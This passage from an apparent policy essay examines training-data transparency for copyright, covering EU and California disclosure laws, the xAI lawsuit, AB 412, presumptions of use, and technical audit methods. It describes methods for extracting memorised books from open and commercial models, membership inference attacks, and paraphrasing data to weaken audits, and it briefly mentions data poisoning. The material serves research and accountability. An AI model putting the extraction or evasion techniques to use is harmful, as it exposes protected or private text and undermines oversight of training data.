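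The committee's argument is stronger when the owner is an unknown illustrator. Two artists can each own the copyright in nearly identical pictures if neither copied the other. An illustrator who sees an AI picture much like her own therefore has to prove that the developer copied her work, or at least had access to it. A court may infer access if her work is famous, but if only a few hundred people have seen it, she needs the developer's records and has to start an expensive lawsuit to get them. The 100 lawsuits show that some owners can get to court, but many of those owners are companies or authors who sue as a group.

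### The European summary

The EU's AI Act deals with all three choices. A provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation that covers where its training data came from and how it obtained and filtered them. It must give this documentation to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body, on request. It must also publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free open-source models still have to publish the summary, but they are exempt from the documentation duty unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

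The Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. Providers name the large public datasets they used and describe their other sources, including licensed data, data from users and machine-generated text. For material they scraped themselves, they list the top 10 per cent of web domains, ranked by how much content they took from each. Small companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

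A developer that scraped ten million domains has to list a million of them. The list will probably include any large pirate library and the website of a major newspaper, but a novelist's own website is less likely to appear. Even if her publisher's domain is listed, she cannot tell whether the developer took her sample chapter or only the page about the publisher's history.

The duty to publish has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. A fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. That is less than the $600 million that detailed records cost in the first example, so such a developer might prefer the fine.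 But the summary does not name individual works, so it gives owners much weaker evidence than a full record would. Most developers will therefore probably find it cheaper to comply.

Jurcys and Fenwick report a fear that transparency rules mainly help large rightsholders enforce the rights they already have. The template lends that fear some support. A newspaper can find its domain on the list and send a lawyer's letter, while a freelance writer whose articles appear on forty websites has to guess which of those sites the developer took them from.

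### California's AB 2013 and trade secrets

California's first training data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their datasets. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) lists what the summary covers, including sources, types of data, personal information and any machine-generated data. The developer must also state whether it bought or licensed the datasets and whether they include copyrighted material.

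The developer of a general chatbot will almost always answer yes to the question about copyrighted material. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that these disclosures are too vague to be useful to creators. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) is slightly more hopeful. An illustrator may learn a dataset's name and when the developer collected it, and can then search the dataset herself if it is public. The law does not expressly require a list of works.

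Hattingh notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have published summaries. Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint, in which xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argued that its datasets are valuable because its rivals do not know what is in them. It also claimed that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing xAI to speak.

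On 5 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The law firm Jones Walker stresses that he found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, he found xAI's trade secret argument too abstract. The company had to show that the information it would have to disclose was a trade secret.

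xAI appealed and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. California replied that the law serves an important interest in informing the public, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

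The distinction between property rules and liability rules also applies to xAI's secrets. xAI relies partly on the Fifth Amendment, which lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. That is a liability rule, but xAI wants a court order to stop the disclosure, which is a property-rule remedy. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), a similar case about health and safety data on pesticides, the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. But it held that a company cannot get an injunction against a lawful taking for public use if it can sue for compensation afterwards. If the courts follow that reasoning, xAI might have to disclose its data and then prove what the secret was worth, much as a novelist in Gans's scheme would have to prove her lost profits.

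The strength of the trade-secret objection depends on what a developer has to disclose and to whom. The name of a public dataset is hardly secret if every developer uses it. A rival could learn much more from the exact proportions of code, books and web pages in the corpus, or from the filters used to select good text. A law can require developers to disclose their sources but not these details. Publishing the details would end their secrecy, but a developer can show them to an auditor who must keep them confidential. The objection is therefore a reason to limit what developers publish, but a poor reason for them not to keep records or let an auditor inspect them.

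### AB 412

A second California bill, AB 412, would have let copyright owners ask developers about particular works. Under the final version, dated 30 June (California Legislature, *Generative artificial intelligence*, 2026), an owner would send the developer proof of identity and the registration numbers of her works. The developer would then have 30 days to search its datasets and other records for copies, including cropped or reformatted ones, and send her a list of any it found. One request could cover many works, but she could normally make only one per model every three months.

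Each day of delay after the deadline would count as a violation worth at least $1,000. If a developer ignored a novelist for 100 days past the deadline, she could claim $100,000, compared with the $3,000 per book paid in Bartz. But she would have to warn the developer 30 days before suing, and the developer would owe nothing if it answered within those 30 days. A developer could therefore ignore every request until a warning arrived, and owners who didn't know they had to send one might never get an answer.

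A larger gap in the bill was that it did not require developers to keep their training data. They would have had to keep owners' requests for as long as the model was in commercial use, plus five years, but to search only the datasets and records they still had. A developer that deleted its corpus after training could have searched its remaining files in good faith and reported that it had found nothing. The bill would have made records more useful to owners without making it any riskier for developers to have none, so developers would have had more reason not to keep them.

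EFF objected that an earlier version of the bill would require developers to do the impossible. The Copyright Office's register cannot be searched automatically on a large scale, and an owner may register a work after the search. Magazines and photographs often appear in group registrations with little information about each item. A forum may contain a registered short story among millions of unregistered posts. EFF also warned that the costs would fall hardest on independent developers, who might leave the state.

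The June version partly addressed this by requiring the owner to supply the registration number. The developer would then have to search its files for one known work, which is much easier than checking every file against the register. The bill also covered only commercial models and exempted those trained solely on licensed works or on datasets that anyone could download for free. But a small company that adapted someone else's model for sale would still count as a developer, and might not have the original training data to search.

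The California Senate Judiciary Committee reproduced other objections from a coalition of industry groups, which said that the bill would expose proprietary information and help owners obtain evidence before a lawsuit. The first concern is weaker here than for AB 2013, since each owner would learn only about her own works. The second is accurate, but supporters would call it the purpose of the bill. The Concept Art Association, one of the bill's sponsors, said that honest developers would also benefit, because they could reassure owners whose works they had not used.

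EFF and the coalition argued that federal copyright law leaves no room for such a state law. The committee thought the bill would probably survive a claim that it directly conflicted with the Copyright Act, because it gave copyright owners information but no new power over the use of their works. It was less sure whether a court would find that the bill obstructed what Congress intended, since the Act already lets owners obtain subpoenas before suing in some situations.

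The bill passed the state Assembly 45 to 16 in May 2025 and the Senate Judiciary Committee 12 to 0 in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *Generative artificial intelligence*. In August 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill without sending it to a final vote. The legislative session has since ended, so the bill's supporters would have to introduce a new one.

### Presuming that the developer used the work

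A law can close the gap in AB 412 by shifting the burden of proof. French senators introduced a bill in December 2025 under which a court would presume that an AI system had used a protected work if some evidence made this plausible. The evidence could come from the system's development, deployment or output. The developer could rebut the presumption by proving that it had not used the work.

In January 2026, members of the European Parliament also called for a presumption that developers could rebut through transparency, as Jurcys and Fenwick mention. The Parliament included the idea in its resolution on copyright and AI that March. The resolution is not binding, because only the Commission can propose EU legislation.

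Under a presumption, missing records count against the developer. The company in the earlier example used 500,000 works. If the owners of another 500,000 works, which it did not use, also have enough evidence to trigger the presumption, the company faces a million claims. Without records, it has an 80 per cent chance of losing each claim and expects to pay $2.4 billion. With records, it has a 90 per cent chance of losing each claim about a work it used, but it defeats all the others. It then expects to pay $1.35 billion, over $1 billion less than without records.

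If all the claims come from owners whose works the developer did use, keeping records still hurts the developer. The records raise its chance of losing from 80 to 90 per cent, which adds $150 million to its expected costs. That is only a quarter of the $600 million in the original example, because the developer now gains less from being unable to say what it used. A presumption therefore gives the strongest incentive to keep records to developers who can use them to disprove false claims, and it also reduces what other developers gain by not having records.

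The result depends heavily on how much evidence an owner needs to trigger the presumption. If a chatbot reproduces two pages of her novel, it is reasonable to ask the developer for an explanation. But if she only has to show that her book is on the internet, almost any author could trigger the presumption against every large developer. The European summary could provide evidence between these extremes, for example by showing that a developer scraped a particular pirate library. Using the summary this way would also give developers a reason to make it as uninformative as the template allows.

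Proving that a corpus does not contain a work is also hard. A developer may have removed the website of an author's publisher and still have her chapters from a fan's blog. If it trained on a dataset that another organisation collected and then deleted, it has no way to check. Requiring a reasonable search would be fairer than demanding certainty. A legislature could also limit the presumption to models trained after the law takes effect, since nobody can go back and record the sources of an old corpus.

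A presumption of use does not establish that the use was unlawful. A French novelist who had not reserved her rights could win on the question of use and still lose the case if Article 4 covers training. An American court that considered the training fair use would also rule against the owner. The presumption relieves owners of having to prove use, but it helps only those who already have a right to refuse or to be paid.

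### Lower penalties in exchange for records

A legislature could instead reduce what developers owe if they keep and disclose complete records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an AI risk workshop, explains that companies may be sued if they reveal a danger before they have a remedy. Participants therefore wanted legal protection for those who disclose. They also favoured giving general information to the public and the details to trusted technical bodies. The workshop discussed risk scenarios, not training data, but the incentives are much the same.

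In the original example, a developer without records has a 20 per cent chance of having to pay $1.5 billion, so it expects to pay $300 million. With records, its chance of losing is 60 per cent. If the law reduced damages from $3,000 to $500 a work for developers with complete records, the developer would expect to pay $150 million with records and would choose to keep them. Any amount below $1,000 a work would have this effect, because 60 per cent of $1,000 equals 20 per cent of $3,000.

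Owners would receive less on average, though they would get paid more often and find out who had used their works. A novelist who wants to refuse the use of her work would lose more, because a $500 penalty would leave her with little more than a liability rule.

A legislature could avoid some of this by keeping the full penalty for works whose owners had clearly refused. Developers would then keep better records of other works, but they would want to leave the refused works out. The legislature could also reduce only the damages that exceed an owner's actual loss, as Gans proposes for training, and make the reduction conditional on disclosure. Or it could require records in exchange for the protection from liability that a levy like Mensch's offers, since honest records would not increase what a developer owes.

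All of these offers depend on someone being able to tell whether a record is complete. A developer with 450,000 licensed works and 50,000 pirated ones has an incentive to list only the licensed works and claim the discount on everything.

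## What an outsider can check about a training corpus

To check whether a developer's record is complete, an outsider has to compare it with the training corpus or the finished model. How much she has to find out depends on the legal rule.

| Rule | What someone has to prove |
|---|---|
| Consent, or damages for lost profits | The developer used this particular work |
| Opt-out | The developer used this work, and its owner had objected in time |
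| Royalty per work | Which works the developer used |
| Share of revenue from models trained on copyrighted works | The developer used at least one such work |
| Share of all AI revenue | How much the developer earned |

A levy on all AI revenue requires checking only the developer's accounts. A royalty per work requires a full list of the works used in training, but the list can contain some mistakes, because a collecting society does little harm if it pays $20 to a few wrong owners. An owner who refused a licence and sues has to prove only one use. In an American civil case, she has to show that the developer more likely than not copied her book. If the court gets this wrong, an innocent developer could have to pay $150,000 or even lose its model.

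### False alarms

Suppose a test detects 90 per cent of the works a developer used and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those it did not use. A collecting society runs the test on 1,000 works, 100 of which the developer used. The test flags 90 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900, so a third of the 135 flagged works are ones the developer did not use.

If the developer had used only 20 of the 1,000 works, the same test would flag 18 of them and 49 that it had not used. In the first case, an owner whose book is flagged has a two-in-three chance of being right that the developer used it, which might be enough for a civil court. In the second case, her chance is about one in four, although the test result for her book is the same.

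A society that knows the error rates can still estimate how many works the developer used. If the developer used *u* works, the test should flag 0.9*u* + 0.05(1,000 − *u*) works on average. Setting this equal to 135 gives *u* = 100. The society can therefore use the test to set the total royalty, although the test is too inaccurate to divide the money fairly.

*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for limiting the share of wrong entries on a list of works identified as training data. Users can add the method to existing tests, but it does not make a weak test stronger. If a test is poor at telling used works from unused ones, the list can be kept accurate only by leaving almost every work off it.

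### Searching the corpus

The most reliable check is to search the corpus for the text. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, did this for OLMo 2, a language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data. They needed thousands of documents that were not in the training data, so they searched 8.3 tebibytes of data for any run of at least 40 words that matched a candidate document. They removed the 156 candidates that had matches. The search could have missed shorter matches and heavily reworded copies.

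The tool OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of training tokens for word-for-word matches with text in a model's answer. It uses a sorted index of the corpus, so doubling the corpus adds only about one step to a search. A match shows where a phrase occurs, but not that the model learned it there.

Small changes can also defeat exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, and the tool did much worse than a rival method on excerpts longer than 15 tokens. Renaming the characters in a copied novel would probably cause similar trouble.

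Both methods require access to the corpus, which few developers give. Without it, an outsider has to look for traces in the model.

### Passages a model can reproduce

If a model can reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a novel, the passage was almost certainly in its training data. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3. They took 100 tokens from a book, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters to the end of the book.

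A passage counted as memorised if the model had at least a 0.1 per cent chance of getting all 50 tokens right. This threshold is stricter than it seems, because even a model that gives each correct token a 90 per cent chance will get all 50 right only about once in 200 attempts.

To check for false alarms, they ran the procedure on books published after the models' training data ended. In one such novel, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, even the most probable passage was over a trillion times less likely than the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. It reproduced only widely copied text, such as Bible verses.

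Extracting a book from a model is therefore strong evidence that the model was trained on it, but failing to extract it proves very little. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96 per cent of the first Harry Potter book and 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, but less than 2 per cent of most books. No model tested had memorised even half a per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta, although the book is in Books3, which Meta used for training. Extraction works best for famous authors, whose books people quote and copy most online, and who can also most easily afford a lawsuit.

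The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. Cooper and colleagues extracted about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that looking only at the most likely continuation from the older Llama 2 70B recovered 7 per cent of the passages from *The Great Gatsby*, while counting less likely continuations as well recovered 21 per cent.

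These calculations need the probability of each token, which anyone can obtain from an open-weight model. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also reports recovering long passages from four closed commercial models. The researchers recovered almost all of the first Harry Potter book from one model, but far less of most other books.

Cooper and colleagues think class actions are a poor way to sue over memorisation because it varies so much from book to book. The plaintiffs in Bartz could sue as a class because their successful claim was about downloading files, which was much the same for every book.

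### Whether a model treats a text as familiar

Training on a text usually raises the probability that a model assigns to it, even if the model could never reproduce the text. Membership inference tests for this increase by measuring how well the model predicts the words of, say, a novel. But any good model can predict a formulaic romance fairly well without having trained on it, so a tester also needs to know how well the model would have predicted the novel if its developer had left it out.

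Researchers can test whether a model was trained on a particular text by training comparison models with and without it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 such models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). Even with 128 comparison models for each test, under typical training conditions the test scored a training text above a non-training text less than 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would achieve 50 per cent. They also found no correlation between success at membership inference and success at extraction, so a text may be detectable by one method and not the other.

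Banaei and colleagues tried the test under better conditions than any real claimant would have. They repeated the last stage of OLMo 2's basic training after inserting one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents into the training data. For comparison, they used the Allen Institute's own model, trained on the same data without the insertions. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, their main test identified only 3.8 per cent of the documents that had appeared once in training. A refined version identified 8.8 per cent.

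In the earlier example of 1,000 works, the main test would find about four of the 100 works the developer used and wrongly flag nine others. When Banaei and colleagues required that no more than about 5 per cent of its flags be wrong, the test flagged no documents.

Repetition makes detection much easier. In a smaller set of scientific papers, the test detected 41 per cent of those inserted four times and 79 per cent of those inserted eight times. A novel that appears in several pirate collections may therefore be detectable if the developer did not remove the duplicates.

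A publisher with many books also has a better chance of detecting training than a single novelist, because it can combine the small traces left by each book. With 13 pairs of documents, Banaei and colleagues had an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. When they used an earlier public version of the model for comparison, they needed 87 pairs.

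These figures depend on finding unused documents that closely resemble the used ones. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused scientific papers with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The model had trained on other scientific papers, which made it assign higher probabilities to all such papers. Testing more papers would not have corrected the mistake.

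Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can establish a reliable false-alarm rate for ordinary membership inference on a commercial model. Doing so would require retraining the model without the disputed work, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money. They could instead compare the work with texts the model wasn't trained on, but those texts differ from it in other ways. Texts published after training ended mention newer events, and an author's unpublished drafts are less polished than the finished book.

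Publishing a book also affects what people write elsewhere on the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne instead. A model trained on encyclopedia articles and fan pages, but on none of her books, would still assign a higher probability to the version with Harry Potter's name. Comparing the two versions would therefore wrongly suggest that the developer had used the novel.

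*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes that a neutral arbiter generate comparison texts in the author's style. This would stop an owner from deliberately choosing texts that make the developer look guilty. But the generated texts may also differ from the author's, so the arbiter has to correct for those differences. Even randomly splitting one blogger's posts left differences between the two halves.

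Near-copies also cause false alarms. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, tested news articles that were not in a model's training data, although similar versions were. They set the false-alarm rate at 1 per cent, but the test wrongly flagged 99.7 per cent of these articles. This matters a great deal to a news agency whose customers may lawfully republish its stories, but less to a novelist, because a model trained on a near-copy of her whole novel has still been trained on her work.

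A developer could also weaken the evidence on purpose by paraphrasing texts before training on them. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) found that membership tests became much less accurate when a model was trained on paraphrases written by other language models, even though the paraphrases kept the meaning. The paper concludes that such tests are not enough on their own to prove a copyright claim.

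### Marker texts

An owner who plans ahead can know the false-alarm rate exactly. Before publishing a web page, she draws a random string of characters and hides it in the page's code. After the model's release, she compares the probability it assigns to her string with the probabilities it assigns to 999 other strings she could have drawn. If the developer never used her page or a copy of it, her string has a one-in-1,000 chance of ranking highest. Zhang and colleagues accept this as sound evidence, as long as the string does not influence anything else on the web.

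The string has to appear in the training data often enough for the model to memorize it. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, looked for random-looking codes that were already in the training data of BLOOM, a 176-billion-weight model, and could reliably detect those that occurred at least 90 times. A newspaper can easily put a string on 90 pages, but a developer that removes repeated text may delete the copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore uses copies that differ slightly. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a trial in which researchers planted such strings in 7,500 books used to train a 1.3-billion-weight model.

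An owner can also put the marker in the wording of her text. Software paraphrases the text, slightly favouring words from a list generated by a secret key. Under the method in *STAMP Your Content* (2025), she publishes one paraphrase and keeps others, made with different keys, private. If a model consistently assigns a higher probability to the published version than to the private ones, its developer probably trained on it.

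*Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of marker with membership inference, using 1,500 documents about invented events. The marker worked perfectly when the model had seen enough marked text, but barely better than guessing when the model had seen very little. Membership inference was nearly perfect in most of the same trials, but it needed comparison texts or models that an owner may not have. To check the marker, the owner needs the model's predictions for each token, which can be expensive to get from a commercial service.

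Invented facts are easier to check. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) describes a method in which an owner plants passages about something that does not exist and later asks the chatbot about it. The owner can do this through an ordinary chat service, but a newspaper can't reasonably publish false stories to catch developers.

Markers suit websites better than novels. Few novelists would let software reword their prose, and a string hidden on an author's website does not appear in a pirated ebook. A filter against data poisoning might also remove markers, because they are text planted to influence a model.

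### Proving which data produced a model

A developer could earn trust in its record of training data by proving that the record is accurate. In 2023 research on such proofs was still "nascent", according to *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023), and developers mostly made general claims that nobody could verify. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a "Proof-of-Training-Data", in which the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. An inspector can then check whether particular data went into the model, partly because models fit a text unusually well just after training on it. In experiments, the procedure caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat.

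*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how an inspector could look for undisclosed data. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals during training and hands over encrypted copies. The inspector picks an interval, repeats the training on the data the developer says it used, and compares the result with the next saved copy. If the two differ too much, she rejects the developer's proof.

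Repeating every interval would cost as much as the original training, so she has to sample. Suppose training had 1,000 intervals and the developer used undisclosed books in ten of them. If she repeats 50 intervals at random, she has about a 40 per cent chance of catching the developer, and she would need to repeat about 260 for a 95 per cent chance. If the books were spread over 100 intervals, repeating 50 would give her a more than 99 per cent chance. Developers usually shuffle their data, which would spread a large undisclosed collection over many intervals and make it hard to hide.

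Banaei and colleagues showed that outsiders can now repeat part of a real developer's training. They reconstructed the exact order of the data and repeated a stage with 50 billion tokens, but the earlier stage, with four trillion tokens, was beyond their budget. They also found that documents inserted early in the stage had lost about four-fifths of their measured effect by its end. An inspector who has copies of the weights saved during training, rather than only the finished model, can look for a document before its effect fades.

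Even a perfect proof shows only which files the developer used. If the developer labels a pirated novel as licensed, the file will still pass, so someone also has to check the contract.

### When the developer kept no records

If the developer kept neither its corpus nor copies of the weights saved during training, the finished model is the only technical evidence left. Extraction may prove that the developer used a famous book, and a publisher may be able to show that the developer used its catalogue. An obscure novel that appeared once in the corpus will probably leave no trace that could convince a court.

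An outsider also cannot tell from the model whether the developer bought or pirated a copy, the difference that decided Bartz, because the same words have much the same effect on a model either way. Ertan and colleagues point out that Judge Alsup relied entirely on documents and the company's own admissions. Owners in a similar case would have to look for emails, payments, former employees or logs of crawler visits to their own websites.

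Weaker evidence could be enough under a different rule. Liu and colleagues could tell very reliably whether a model had trained on some version of an article, but not which version. A court applying the French senators' proposed presumption might find that result enough to require an explanation from the developer. A royalty per work would be harder to make workable, because calculating the total from a noisy test requires known error rates.

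### A confidential audit

An auditor could search a corpus on the developer's own machines, as The New York Times's lawyers did, so the developer would not have to publish it. Before training, the developer would give her a fingerprint of every file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Owners would send her their works, and she would tell each owner only whether the corpus contained that owner's works. A collecting society would receive a list of its members' works in the corpus. Nobody would receive the developer's filters or the proportions in which it mixed its sources.

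One audit could serve every owner and would cost far less than thousands of separate searches. But a rival developer might pose as an owner and submit thousands of texts to find out what the corpus contains, so the auditor would need to ask for proof of ownership.

She would also have to make sure the developer had shown her everything. With the developer that has 450,000 licensed works and 50,000 pirated ones, she could draw 50 works at random from the storage that the training software reads and ask for the contract for each. She would have a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one pirated work. Drawing the works from the developer's list would be useless, because the developer could leave the pirated ones off it.

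A developer might still train on a second corpus that the auditor never sees. Repeating some intervals of training would help to reveal it, as would extracting text from the model. If the model can reproduce half of a bestseller that is missing from the disclosed corpus, the developer needs to explain how. Extraction suits this purpose because it produces few false alarms, the auditor can choose famous books to test, and she can show that the record is incomplete without finding every hidden work.

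If developers choose and pay the auditor, she has a reason to be lenient. A regulator or a court could instead appoint her and charge the developer.

### Checks that also serve safety

Some of these checks would be useful even if developers owed creators nothing.

| Check | Use for consent or payment | Use for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the corpus | Finds a particular work | Finds hazardous material, personal data and leaked test questions |
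| Tracing an output | Finds possible sources of a copied passage | Finds possible sources of a false or dangerous answer |
| Extraction | Shows that a model memorised a work | Shows whether a model can reveal personal data |
| Membership inference on a collection | Supports a publisher's claim | Suggests whether a developer trained on a set of test questions |
| Marker texts | Show that a developer used marked pages | Little |
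| Training proof | Shows whether a list of works is complete | Shows whether a developer used undisclosed hazardous data |
| Revenue audit | Sets the amount of a levy | None |

The overlap is largest for training proofs. Choi and colleagues intended theirs partly to show whether a developer had trained a model on specific harmful sources. The overlap is smaller for searches, because an owner can give the auditor the text to look for, but nobody outside the attack knows what a poisoned page says. To find poisoned pages, the auditor would have to look for suspicious patterns or start from a website she knows an attacker controlled.

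False alarms also matter less in a search for poisoned data than in a copyright case. If an auditor wrongly flags 45 harmless pages, the developer can remove them and lose almost nothing. A developer that wrongly had to pay $150,000 for each of 45 books would lose $6.75 million.

Matching works to their owners and dividing the money are needed only for payment. A levy on all AI revenue needs neither a search of the corpus nor a training proof, so a legislature that chose such a levy would have to pass a separate law requiring the checks that matter for safety.
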